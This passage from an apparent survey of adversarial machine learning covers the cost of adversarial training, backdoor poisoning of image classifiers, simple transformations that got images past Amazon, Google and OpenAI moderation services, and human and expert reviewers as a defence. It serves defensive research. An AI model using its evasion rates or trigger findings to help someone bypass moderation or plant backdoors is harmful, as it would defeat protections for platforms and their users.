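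Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Write q for the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, r for robust accuracy and g for the loss of clean accuracy. If an ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong and all errors matter equally, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors when

q · r > (1 − q) · g.

Based on the average ℓ∞ figures and the architecture gaps, attacks would have to make up more than 12% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100 for the defence to prevent more errors than it adds. Few systems are attacked that often. But if one successful attack did as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the CIFAR-10 threshold would drop to 0.14%.

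### Do several weak defences make a strong one?

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, loses the least accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 test, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. Combining models can therefore recover some accuracy, but it is much harder to gain robustness by combining weak defences.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of defences against adaptive white-box attacks. One of them, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the results differ too much. The combination looks sensible because reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at distinguishing attacked images from ordinary ones.

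The adaptive attack beat feature squeezing on every image tested. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the change was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full combination. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60. An image whose three versions get similar answers will usually fool colour reduction too, so the combination can hardly be easier to fool than colour reduction alone. The CIFAR-10 attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

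He and colleagues also ran three unrelated detectors side by side and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The change needed to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see. The attack lowered the highest of the three alarm scores until no detector flagged the image. Because an attacker can adapt to all three detectors in this way, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied, which would predict that three detectors each missing 10% of attacks would together miss only one in 1,000. The detectors also shared weaknesses, as images made to fool one fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time.

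Combining defences can still catch more of a given set of attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of applications built on language models, found that each of three defences caught some attacks that the other two missed. However, a rule tuned to the application balanced security and usefulness better than blocking every request that any defence flagged.

### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

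Defences against different threats can interfere with one another. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small patch on some training images of one class and left their labels correct. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same data.

| Dataset | Backdoor success after ordinary training | After adversarial training |
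|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With a fifth as many poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 figures were 15.2% and 88.9%. Training a network to have narrow, provable intervals also made the backdoor more successful.

Weng and colleagues' explanation builds on work by Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on fragile patterns, so it relies instead on features that survive a perturbation, such as a bold patch that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* preferred this narrower claim, that robust networks pick up triggers consistent with the label, to the claim of a general trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness.

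Later results support the narrower reading. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) varied the attack used in training. Against a checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after ℓ∞ training with a budget of 12/255. A budget of 16/255 nearly eliminated it, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on slightly warped images cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.03% and kept clean accuracy at 84.21%. Warping distorts a checkerboard that would stay recognisable after a small change in brightness.

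The opposite held for a backdoor triggered by a faint picture blended over the whole image. Training against ℓ∞ changes of only 4/255 reduced its success from 98.47% to 4.56%, while training against warping did little. Gao and colleagues therefore trained against both kinds of change at once. Average success across seven backdoors fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy also fell by about 13 points.

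*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also reports a case in which adversarial training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% or less. But an attacker can choose a trigger to withstand this defence. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation, and adversarial training did not weaken it in any of three network designs. The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor therefore depends on the trigger, which the defender does not know.

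A defender who needs protection from both adversarial examples and backdoors may do better to search for triggers after adversarial training than to rely on filtering beforehand. In Weng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with a complex watermark trigger, Neural Cleanse cut the attack's success rate from 49.7% to 4.0% in adversarially trained networks, but only from 96.3% to 39.8% in ordinarily trained ones. Spectral signatures was less accurate with adversarial training. At the highest poisoning rate, about half the images it removed were poisoned, compared with all of them under ordinary training. The attack also changed from dirty-label to clean-label in both comparisons, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

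Other conflicts are hard to foresee. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) gives a procedure for predicting them by checking defences two at a time, but it does not account for lost accuracy. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran about 700 combinations and found that the result can depend on the order of defences within a stage. Getting the software to work together was also an obstacle, and they included only 11 of the 35 defences they surveyed in the system. Defences can also have side effects beyond evasion and poisoning. *Amulet* (2025) notes that adversarial training can make it easier to extract private information from a model and can worsen unfair treatment of some groups.

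### Layers outside the classifier

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue for a different kind of combination in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. They treat the classifier as one component of a larger IT system and call defences inside the model a last line of defence that other measures should reinforce, because adaptive attackers had beaten every general defence published by then.

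Their argument turns on the attacker's costs. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest route, which may be bribing an employee or replacing a file. Closing that route makes an attack on the model more attractive, and protecting the model alone leaves the cheaper route open. They therefore combine four types of measure:

- **Legal:** rules and penalties that deter some attackers.
- **Organisational:** background checks on developers, or a guard who watches several automated border gates.
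- **Technical:** digital signatures on data and models, detailed training logs, and extra sensors that expose a fake face or fingerprint.
- **Specific to AI:** adversarial training, data filtering and the other defences in the table.

Signatures can reveal that someone altered a dataset after its owner signed it, but not that the owner had already collected poisoned images.

Berghoff and colleagues also suggest running several classifiers in parallel and raising an alarm when they disagree. Because adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, they recommend using different designs trained on separate data. They expect this to help, but only on intuition, and the results of He and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gain would be large. The case for layering different types of defence is stronger, because a perturbation that fools three detectors does not also forge a signature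 or get around an upload limit. However, this argument rests on security practice, and Berghoff and colleagues report no experiment that measures the benefit.

### Tests of deployed moderation services

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory models, but in July 2026 Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested three commercial services that websites use to screen images: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. Their paper, *Old Tricks, New Models*, tried seven simple changes that require no knowledge of the service: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise, conversion to greyscale, swapped colour channels and inverted colours.

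The main test used 1,000 pornographic images. Each service flagged between 912 and 985 of them at first, and the failure rate is the share of those flagged images that it accepted after they were changed. For noise and blur, the researchers used the strongest version that kept a standard measure of visual similarity above a chosen limit. The last row uses a limit of 0.6, where 1 means identical.

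| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Random black and white dots | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

OpenAI's service, which the researchers tested more widely, did worse on other material. In a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm content, inverting the colours got 34.66% of flagged images past the filter. Self-harm images got through most easily. These rates measure how often a service changed its decision, not its overall accuracy, because the test used each service's first answer as the baseline.

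Such changes differ from optimised attacks in both method and size. Someone who inverts an image's colours does not try to hide the change or search for a weakness in the classifier. If inversion moves a typical value by half its range, the change to a 224 by 224 pixel image has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certificates described earlier reach radii of only 1 or 2. A classifier with an excellent RobustBench score could still fail this test, and a service that passed it might still be fooled by a faint perturbation designed to fool it.

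Crude changes are also more dependable for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised attacks transfer less well when the attacker's substitute model has a different design or different training data. But a defender can sometimes undo a crude change exactly. Inverting an inverted image restores the original, so a service that checked every upload and its negative would catch every inverted image whose original it had flagged. This would double the number of checks and add some false alarms. Random dots can't be undone exactly because they destroy part of the picture.

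Alecci and colleagues conclude that websites should not rely on these services alone. They recommend testing the services regularly on realistically altered images and having software or people recheck uncertain and high-risk images.

### Two worked choices

A hypothetical photo-sharing site screens a million uploads a day, 1,000 of them from people trying to evade its filter. The site's own staff chose the training data. Attackers control the whole image, see whether the site accepts it and can try again. They don't have to keep their changes small.

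An adversarially trained filter would be a poor replacement. If it lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy, as on CIFAR-10, it would make about 76,000 extra mistakes a day on uploads from honest users while stopping at most 1,000 attacks. A certificate with a small radius would not cover inverted colours or stickers. The site should first train and test its filter on crude changes, then hide the scores and limit repeated attempts. It could reserve a robust model for a second check on uploads from suspicious accounts, and send doubtful cases to reviewers.

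A company might scrape a million labelled photographs to train a classifier for parcels in its own warehouse. Outsiders cannot edit the camera images, but they can post poisoned photographs online and later stick a trigger on a parcel. Limiting queries would not prevent this attack, because the poisoning happens before the classifier exists.

Partition voting could guarantee protection only against a very small attack. If someone planted 1,000 images, or 0.1% of the data, the company would need to split the data into at least 2,000 parts to have any chance of a certificate, leaving 500 images to train each model. The company would do better to photograph 1,000 parcels itself. It can use these trusted images to help filter the scraped data and, after training, to search the network for triggers. Adding adversarial training would be risky, since ℓ∞ training can strengthen triggers such as stickers.

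If the company later let customers upload their own pictures, it would also face evasion attacks, as the photo site does. It would then need defences against both evasion and backdoors, and would have to repeat the backdoor tests after adding any protection against evasion.

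## Can people see the manipulations that fool a classifier?

Sending doubtful cases to reviewers helps only if the reviewers can tell that something is wrong. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". A person might notice the alteration, might still recognise the cat, or might guess that the classifier would label it "dog". Researchers have tested all three abilities, and people can have one without the others. Someone who doesn't notice the alteration can still catch the error, because the label is "dog" and the picture shows a cat.

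### Noticing the change

People miss most faint perturbations, even when they are looking for them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest changes, but spotted changes with some consistency at a budget of 4.8, presumably out of 255 brightness steps. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

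Some attacks are much easier to see than others with the same budget, so the budget alone is a poor guide to what people will notice. In a second test from the same paper, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. All four attacks used a budget of 16/255. The participants picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others. Because they had to pick half of the images, the average across the four attacks was bound to be 50%, so these figures show only how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them.

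Even a sticker-like patch can be hard to spot if the attacker chooses its position and colours to blend in. *IAP* (2025) describes such an attack and a test on 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom knew about adversarial examples. Shown a clean image beside an altered one, they identified the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another patch attack.

The designers of these attacks ran the last three tests themselves, on small groups, and low detection rates made their attacks look better. A choice between "altered" and "clean" also doesn't record how sure people are. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which people rate each image on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" and must pass attention checks.

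### Radiologists and tampered mammograms

An attacker can also change what a picture shows. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this on mammograms (breast X-rays) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a classifier to detect cancer, using images from 1,284 women. They also built two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into images without cancer and one to remove it from images with cancer. Both were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and a second learns to tell them from real images.

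The classifier was right about 363 of 438 real test images. It changed its answer on the tampered versions of 251 of those 363 (69.1%). Removing cancer from the image changed its answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting cancer changed it in 209 of 319.

Unlike a faint perturbation, which leaves the true content visible, these attacks can make an image appear to show a tumour, which the classifier then reports. Even a competent doctor could reach the same wrong conclusion, so the main defence that relies on the image alone is to notice that it is fake. Zhou and colleagues chose this kind of attack because they expected radiologists to catch ordinary perturbations easily, by seeing that the classifier's answer did not match the tissue.

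Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether each image was real or fake, or said they were unsure. They made no diagnosis. They first looked at 200 real images, then judged a mixture of 436, about half of them fake. For training, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake version and the difference between the two. They then judged 440 new images, again about half fake.

| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes spotted, before training | Fakes spotted, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
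|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only Reader 3, who spotted many more fakes and still recognised nearly all the real images. Reader 2 also spotted more fakes, but mainly by becoming more suspicious of real and fake images alike. This reader rejected 51% of fakes and 35% of real images before training, and 65% and 51% afterwards, so the gap between the two rates went from 16 points to 14. Reader 5 got worse at spotting fakes.

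After the training, the five readers spotted an average of 49% of fakes, up from 46%, but recognised 78% of real images, down from 83%. These averages give little support for using the training as it stands, although Zhou and colleagues consider it promising. It was brief and had no teacher, so better training might be more effective.

Neither experience nor time spent predicted accuracy. Reader 4, the most accurate, had seven years of experience and spent 51 minutes on the first mixed set, about seven seconds per image. Reader 5, the least accurate, spent 136 minutes on the same set. The readers were also no better at spotting the more dangerous kind of fake, in which the generator had removed a cancer. Before training, they caught between 24% and 68% of these fakes, although the set contained only 38 of them.

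Zhou and colleagues argue that a clinic could tolerate some false alarms to catch attacks. Whether it could depends on how common attacks are. If one image in every 1,000 were fake, a reader as good as Reader 4 would flag about 60 of the real images and, on average, 0.7 fakes, so only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

The study may also understate what a hospital could detect, because a radiologist at work can compare an image with earlier scans and the patient's notes. Nobody made a diagnosis, so the study does not show how often tampering would lead a radiologist to miss a cancer or report one that isn't there.

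### Naming the right class

Faint perturbations usually leave people's answers unchanged, partly because people and networks rely on different information. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared ten radiologists with neural networks on 720 mammogram examinations, with the images blurred by varying amounts. Blurring made the networks less accurate on soft-tissue lesions but had no effect on the radiologists, while on tiny calcium deposits it harmed both. For the soft-tissue lesions, much of the fine detail that the networks used lay outside the areas that the radiologists found most suspicious. An attacker who altered only that detail might therefore mislead a network without affecting a radiologist, although the study tested no attacks.

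People are affected to some degree, though. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns that interrupted visual processing. In each session, people chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, after blurring the input roughly as the eye does. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, which is large enough to see.

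Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the experiment included a control with the same perturbations turned upside down. Flipping the noise keeps its amount and texture but breaks its match with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged pets, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on the control.

In another test, neither of the answers offered was correct. People might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they chose the class the researchers had targeted more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see. However, the drop in accuracy was small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, put it at less than 10%, while networks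 misclassified the same kind of picture with high confidence.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still name the right class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later tested this with pictures of cats and dogs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. The difference is small, and may have arisen only because the perturbation covered useful parts of the picture.

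Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether perturbations can influence people's judgements without causing errors. They showed people two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People could look for as long as they liked. At a budget of only 2/255, they picked the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

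With about 390 people in each experiment, the preference was too consistent to be chance, and it grew with the perturbation budget. But people were choosing between two nearly identical pictures, and their preference does not mean they mistook what either one showed. When people classified single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so a reviewer who has to name the object would lose little accuracy to such an attack.

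### Perturbations made with robust networks

The result changes when the attacker computes the perturbation on an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab. They limited each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 30, on images with 150,528 values.

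Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

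The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues probably explain the difference. An attack on an ordinary network can change those features without visibly changing the object, but an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use, for example by giving a dog's face the outline of a bird.

A budget of 30 is large by the standards of robustness tests. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean length of about 6, a fifth as much. But 30 is still much less than the typical distance of 130 between two unrelated photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of size 30 does not affect people. People were also harder to fool than the robust networks, and typically needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same effect.

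Smaller perturbation budgets may sometimes be enough to change what people see as well as what the classifier outputs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on one robust classifier often did this, although this was the researchers' own impression. The finding is consistent with the human evaluation on CIFAR-10 by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which people misclassified many of the pictures that had fooled a robust network.

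A reviewer who sees only the altered picture cannot recover the original label, whether or not the reviewer counts as fooled. Making a classifier more robust can make the reviewer less useful as a second check, because the attacks that still succeed are more likely to mislead both the classifier and the reviewer.

### Are people simply immune?

The common claim that adversarial examples do not affect people is roughly true only when the perturbation is faint and was computed on an ordinary network, and the viewer has time to look and just has to name the object. The claim is false for perturbations computed on robust networks, and it does not cover whether people notice tampering.

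The evidence that people are immune also comes from weak attacks. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so every experiment here used perturbations designed for something else and relied on them transferring to people. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how easily small changes can alter what people see. When an attack designed for an ordinary network fails on people, the failure shows only that this attack doesn't transfer to them.

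### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a classifier's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. A network had confidently labelled these patterns as objects, such as a yellow blob labelled "bagel".

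In the first experiment, people were given the machine's label and a random one, and chose the machine's label 74% of the time. Across all eight experiments, more than 80% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images, and suggested that people could help defend against attacks.

Dujmović and colleagues objected that counting the people who beat chance reveals little about how often they were right. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the machine on two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would count too. They recalculated the average agreement from the original data:

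| Pictures | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with the machine's label and a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the machine's first and second choices | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, with every label on display | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73% | 50% |
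| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The row with 48 labels covers two experiments with nearly identical results. None of their 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures.

New experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people mostly choose by eliminating unlikely labels. A network labelled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". People can easily guess that label if the alternatives are neither orange nor curved, but it is much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such patterns, people choosing from four labels agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. When the alternatives shared the pattern's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%. On a new set of static-like images made with a standard gradient attack, people did no better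 than chance.

The criticism does not remove the effect, since agreement in the original experiments was above chance. But it undermines the suggestion that people could intuitively predict a classifier's errors in use, where there may be 1,000 possible labels and nobody has narrowed them down. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. The ability seems most useful for visible patches, which sometimes look like miniature versions of objects in the attacker's target class.

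A reviewer rarely needs this ability, because the system can display the classifier's answer. It would be more useful to someone testing a classifier before use, who wants to know which kinds of picture it is likely to misclassify.

### Inspecting training data

People who inspect training data can see each image's label, so they can look for mismatches. Zeng and colleagues, who designed Meta-Sift, tested how well this works. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three experts to each set to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label.

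| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 91.67% |
| Image and label | 10 | 89.2% |
| Image only (clean-label) | 5 | Under 14% |

The experts also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Flagging 10% of the images at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned ones, so inspection detected clean-label attacks little better than guessing would.

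At these rates, about 818 of the 900 clean images in each set would pass inspection. If the attacker had changed both images and labels, about 11 poisoned images would also pass, and the poisoned share would fall from 10% to 1.3%. If the attacker had changed only the images, about 86 poisoned images would pass, and the share would fall only to 9.5%.

Even 1.3% poison can be too much in a set that a defender plans to trust, since eight poisoned images in 1,000 (0.8%) were enough to defeat the repair method I-BAU. Human inspection is therefore a good way to reduce mislabelled poison in a large dataset, but it is risky when the goal is a small set that must be perfectly clean.

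The experts knew they were looking for poisoned images, so workers doing routine labelling might catch fewer. On the other hand, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, and some triggers might be easier to see in larger images. Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, so they did not measure the effect of resolution.

In these tests, the experts caught changed labels far better than the older automatic methods did, but they did worse than most of those methods against clean-label attacks. Defenders therefore most need software that defends against clean-label attacks, but Abad and colleagues found that researchers have tested the vast majority of backdoor defences only on attacks that change labels, which people can largely catch themselves.

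### Which attacks a person can catch

A person is well placed to catch an attack when the picture doesn't match its label. This is the case for faint perturbations generated from ordinary networks, where the photograph still shows a cat but the classifier labels it "dog", and for mislabelled training data and most visible stickers. The reviewer doesn't have to notice the perturbation or understand the attack, but does have to look at the picture and judge it independently.

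People struggle to spot a manipulation when the picture and the label agree. In clean-label poisoning the label is correct, so the only clue is an alteration that most people miss. In a tampered mammogram the false diagnosis matches the false tissue, and specialists differed widely in how many fakes they could spot. A strong perturbation computed using a robust network can also make the picture resemble the attacker's class. To detect these attacks, defenders need evidence from outside the picture, such as a digital signature, the original file or an earlier scan of the same patient.

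## What can a human reviewer add to a running classifier?

A person can often see that a classifier has mislabelled an attacked picture, but a busy system makes too many decisions for people to check them all. How much reviewers help therefore depends on which cases they see and how they judge them.

### An analyst behind the detector

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, reviewed defences against evasion and poisoning and proposed placing a human analyst behind an automatic detector. The software screens every input, and the analyst looks only at what it flags. They give the analyst several jobs:

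- **Characterising the attack.** A detector reports only that an input is unusual. An analyst can work out what kind of attack it is.
- **Choosing the response.** The analyst might block the attacker's access, or stop an action already under way because it relied on a decision the attacker had manipulated.
- **Labelling cases.** The analyst marks some flagged inputs as "attack" or "no attack", and the detector learns from these labels.

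Even a perfect detector would leave the first two jobs to a person. The labelling is meant to improve detectors that are good but far from perfect. One example is the group's own detector, ADA, which checks whether an image causes unusual activity inside the network. The group reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker knew everything about the classifier and ADA. At the perturbation size that worked best for the attacker, about 25% of the attacked images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

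ADA takes many separate measurements of how unusual an image is. Under the proposal, a second classifier, which could be as simple as a logistic regression, would learn from the analyst's labels how much weight to give each measurement. Suppose a blurry camera raises one measurement, while attacks raise both that one and another. After enough labels, the detector would stop flagging images for blur alone. Miller and colleagues would also train software to sort attacks into types as the analyst does, because a detector may flag far more cases than an expert has time to inspect.

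They did not test any of this, and their own review gives reason for caution. It describes a detector trained on known attacks that worked well against those attacks but poorly when the attacker switched to an unknown strategy, so an analyst's labels should help most against attackers who reuse known strategies. The proposal reduces this risk by adding labels to a detector that already works without them, so an unfamiliar attack can still look unusual.

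Miller and colleagues also warn against relying on people as the only check. If an attacker knows everything about a robust classifier and makes a large enough change to fool it, the remaining safeguard is that someone might notice the change. But in many applications people rarely or never look at the inputs.

The later recommendations by Berghoff and colleagues and by Alecci and colleagues also allow for human checks alongside automatic ones.

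### Can explanation maps help the analyst?

People miss most faint perturbations, so some researchers want to give analysts an explanation map along with the image. The map colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and the map highlights an empty patch of carpet, the analyst has reason to be suspicious.

However, an attacker can manipulate the map too. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that change a classifier's explanation without changing its prediction. The paper compares two adversarial images. The map for one reveals the attacker's target class, and the manipulated map for the other hides it. An analyst who trusted the second map would be worse off than one who had only the image.

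An accurate map may not help much either. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show a photograph of a peacock that a classifier labels "scorpion" after a tiny perturbation. They point out that this answer has no plausible explanation for an analyst to find.

McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the explanation map with a model of where people look when they classify the same image. A mismatch could mean that the image was manipulated, but also that the classifier is faulty or that the object does not stand out. Models of human attention are themselves neural networks, and the paper cites evidence that attackers can fool them too.

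The group also built a prototype in which users sort cards into "poisoned" and "benign". Each card shows an image, some information about it and an explanation map, and a detector learns from the users' choices. The paper reports no results. Its research questions are whether analysts detect attacks better than software does, which explanations they find "useful and convincing", and how a system can collect labels in a hostile setting without letting attackers poison the model that learns from them. A manipulated explanation map may be convincing without being useful.

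### When should a classifier pass a case on?

Many systems have no separate detector and send people the cases the classifier finds difficult. This is called deferral. The usual rule compares the expected cost of each choice. Write e for the classifier's estimated chance of being wrong, h for the reviewer's chance of being wrong, and c for the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The system should defer when

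e > h + c.

If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong and each review carries a penalty equal to 0.02 of an error, the system sends them every case with an estimated error above 0.07, the sum of the two. It would send a dark, blurred photograph with an estimated error of 0.30, but not a clear one with an estimated error of 0.01.

This works for ordinary mistakes because classifiers tend to be less certain when they are wrong. An attacker can break that link by continuing projected gradient descent after the label changes, which can make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. The attacked picture might have an estimated error of 0.01 even though the classifier is certain to be wrong. Since 0.01 is less than 0.05 + 0.02, the picture is not sent to the reviewer. It would not be sent even if review were free, because 0.01 is still below the reviewer's own error rate of 0.05.

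Error estimates can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial ones. Out of 10,000 ordinary pictures with an estimated error of 0.01, the classifier should get about 100 wrong. An attacker deliberately makes a picture that the classifier gets wrong but that still has an estimated error of 0.01.

Deferral catches some real attacks. For example, NIST describes a phishing-page detector that sent crudely altered images to analysts. But those cases cannot show how many other attacks the detector accepted with confidence.

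Deferral can also reveal information to an attacker. Miller and colleagues advise against answering "don't know" to a suspected attack if the attacker can see the answer, because the attacker could then learn what the detector flags. A noticeable delay while a person reviews the case could also reveal that the input was flagged.

### Deferral that resists attack

Recent work tries to make the choice between classifier and reviewer robust. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which a separate network, the router, assigns each case to a finished classifier or one of several finished experts. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied a single network that learns to classify and to defer at the same time. With ten classes and three experts, this network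 produces thirteen scores, one for each. It answers with the highest-scoring class unless an expert scores higher, in which case that expert decides.

In both designs, a perturbation can keep a case away from a reliable expert or send it to one who is bad at that kind of case. The defences train the network to keep its choice stable, much as TRADES does for ordinary classification. For each possible outcome j, the training loss includes

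L(s(x)/ρ, j) + κ · max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖, with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here s(x) is the list of scores and g(x) is the list of gaps between outcome j's score and each of the others. The constants ρ and κ balance accuracy against stability. Suppose "cat" scores 5 and the first expert scores 3, a gap of 2. If the worst perturbation moves that gap to −1, the system defers instead of answering "cat", and the change of 3 in the gap raises the loss.

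The one-network method needs a separate attack for every outcome, which makes training slow. With thirteen outcomes and ten attack steps, it takes 1 + 13 × 10 = 131 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 1 + 10 = 11 times as many.

The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, including the experts' answers. The general attack is designed to make the system perform as badly as possible. The steering attack pushes the system towards one target, which was the weakest expert in the CIFAR-100 test and a randomly chosen class or expert in the other two tests.

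| Test | Training | No attack | General attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, separate router | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, separate router | Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one network | Standard | 82.67% | 27.47% | 19.80% |
| CIFAR-10, one network | Robust | 75.60% | 52.00% | 68.67% |
| Skin images, one network | Standard | 83.39% | 30.82% | 27.08% |
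| Skin images, one network | Robust | 81.80% | 71.12% | 80.65% |

The standard systems were very easy to attack. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who changed only who got each case, and not the classifier's or the experts' answers, cut accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. Adding good experts therefore does not protect a system if an attacker controls the routing.

Robust training helped in every test, but the absolute figures are less impressive than the gains. On CIFAR-10, the robust system with three experts got 52.00% right at a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifiers get about 75% right at that budget without experts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the deferral system used a very small network, but it shows that robust deferral is not yet a substitute for a robust classifier. On the skin images, 71.12% is only slightly better than labelling every picture an ordinary mole,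 which would be right about two thirds of the time.

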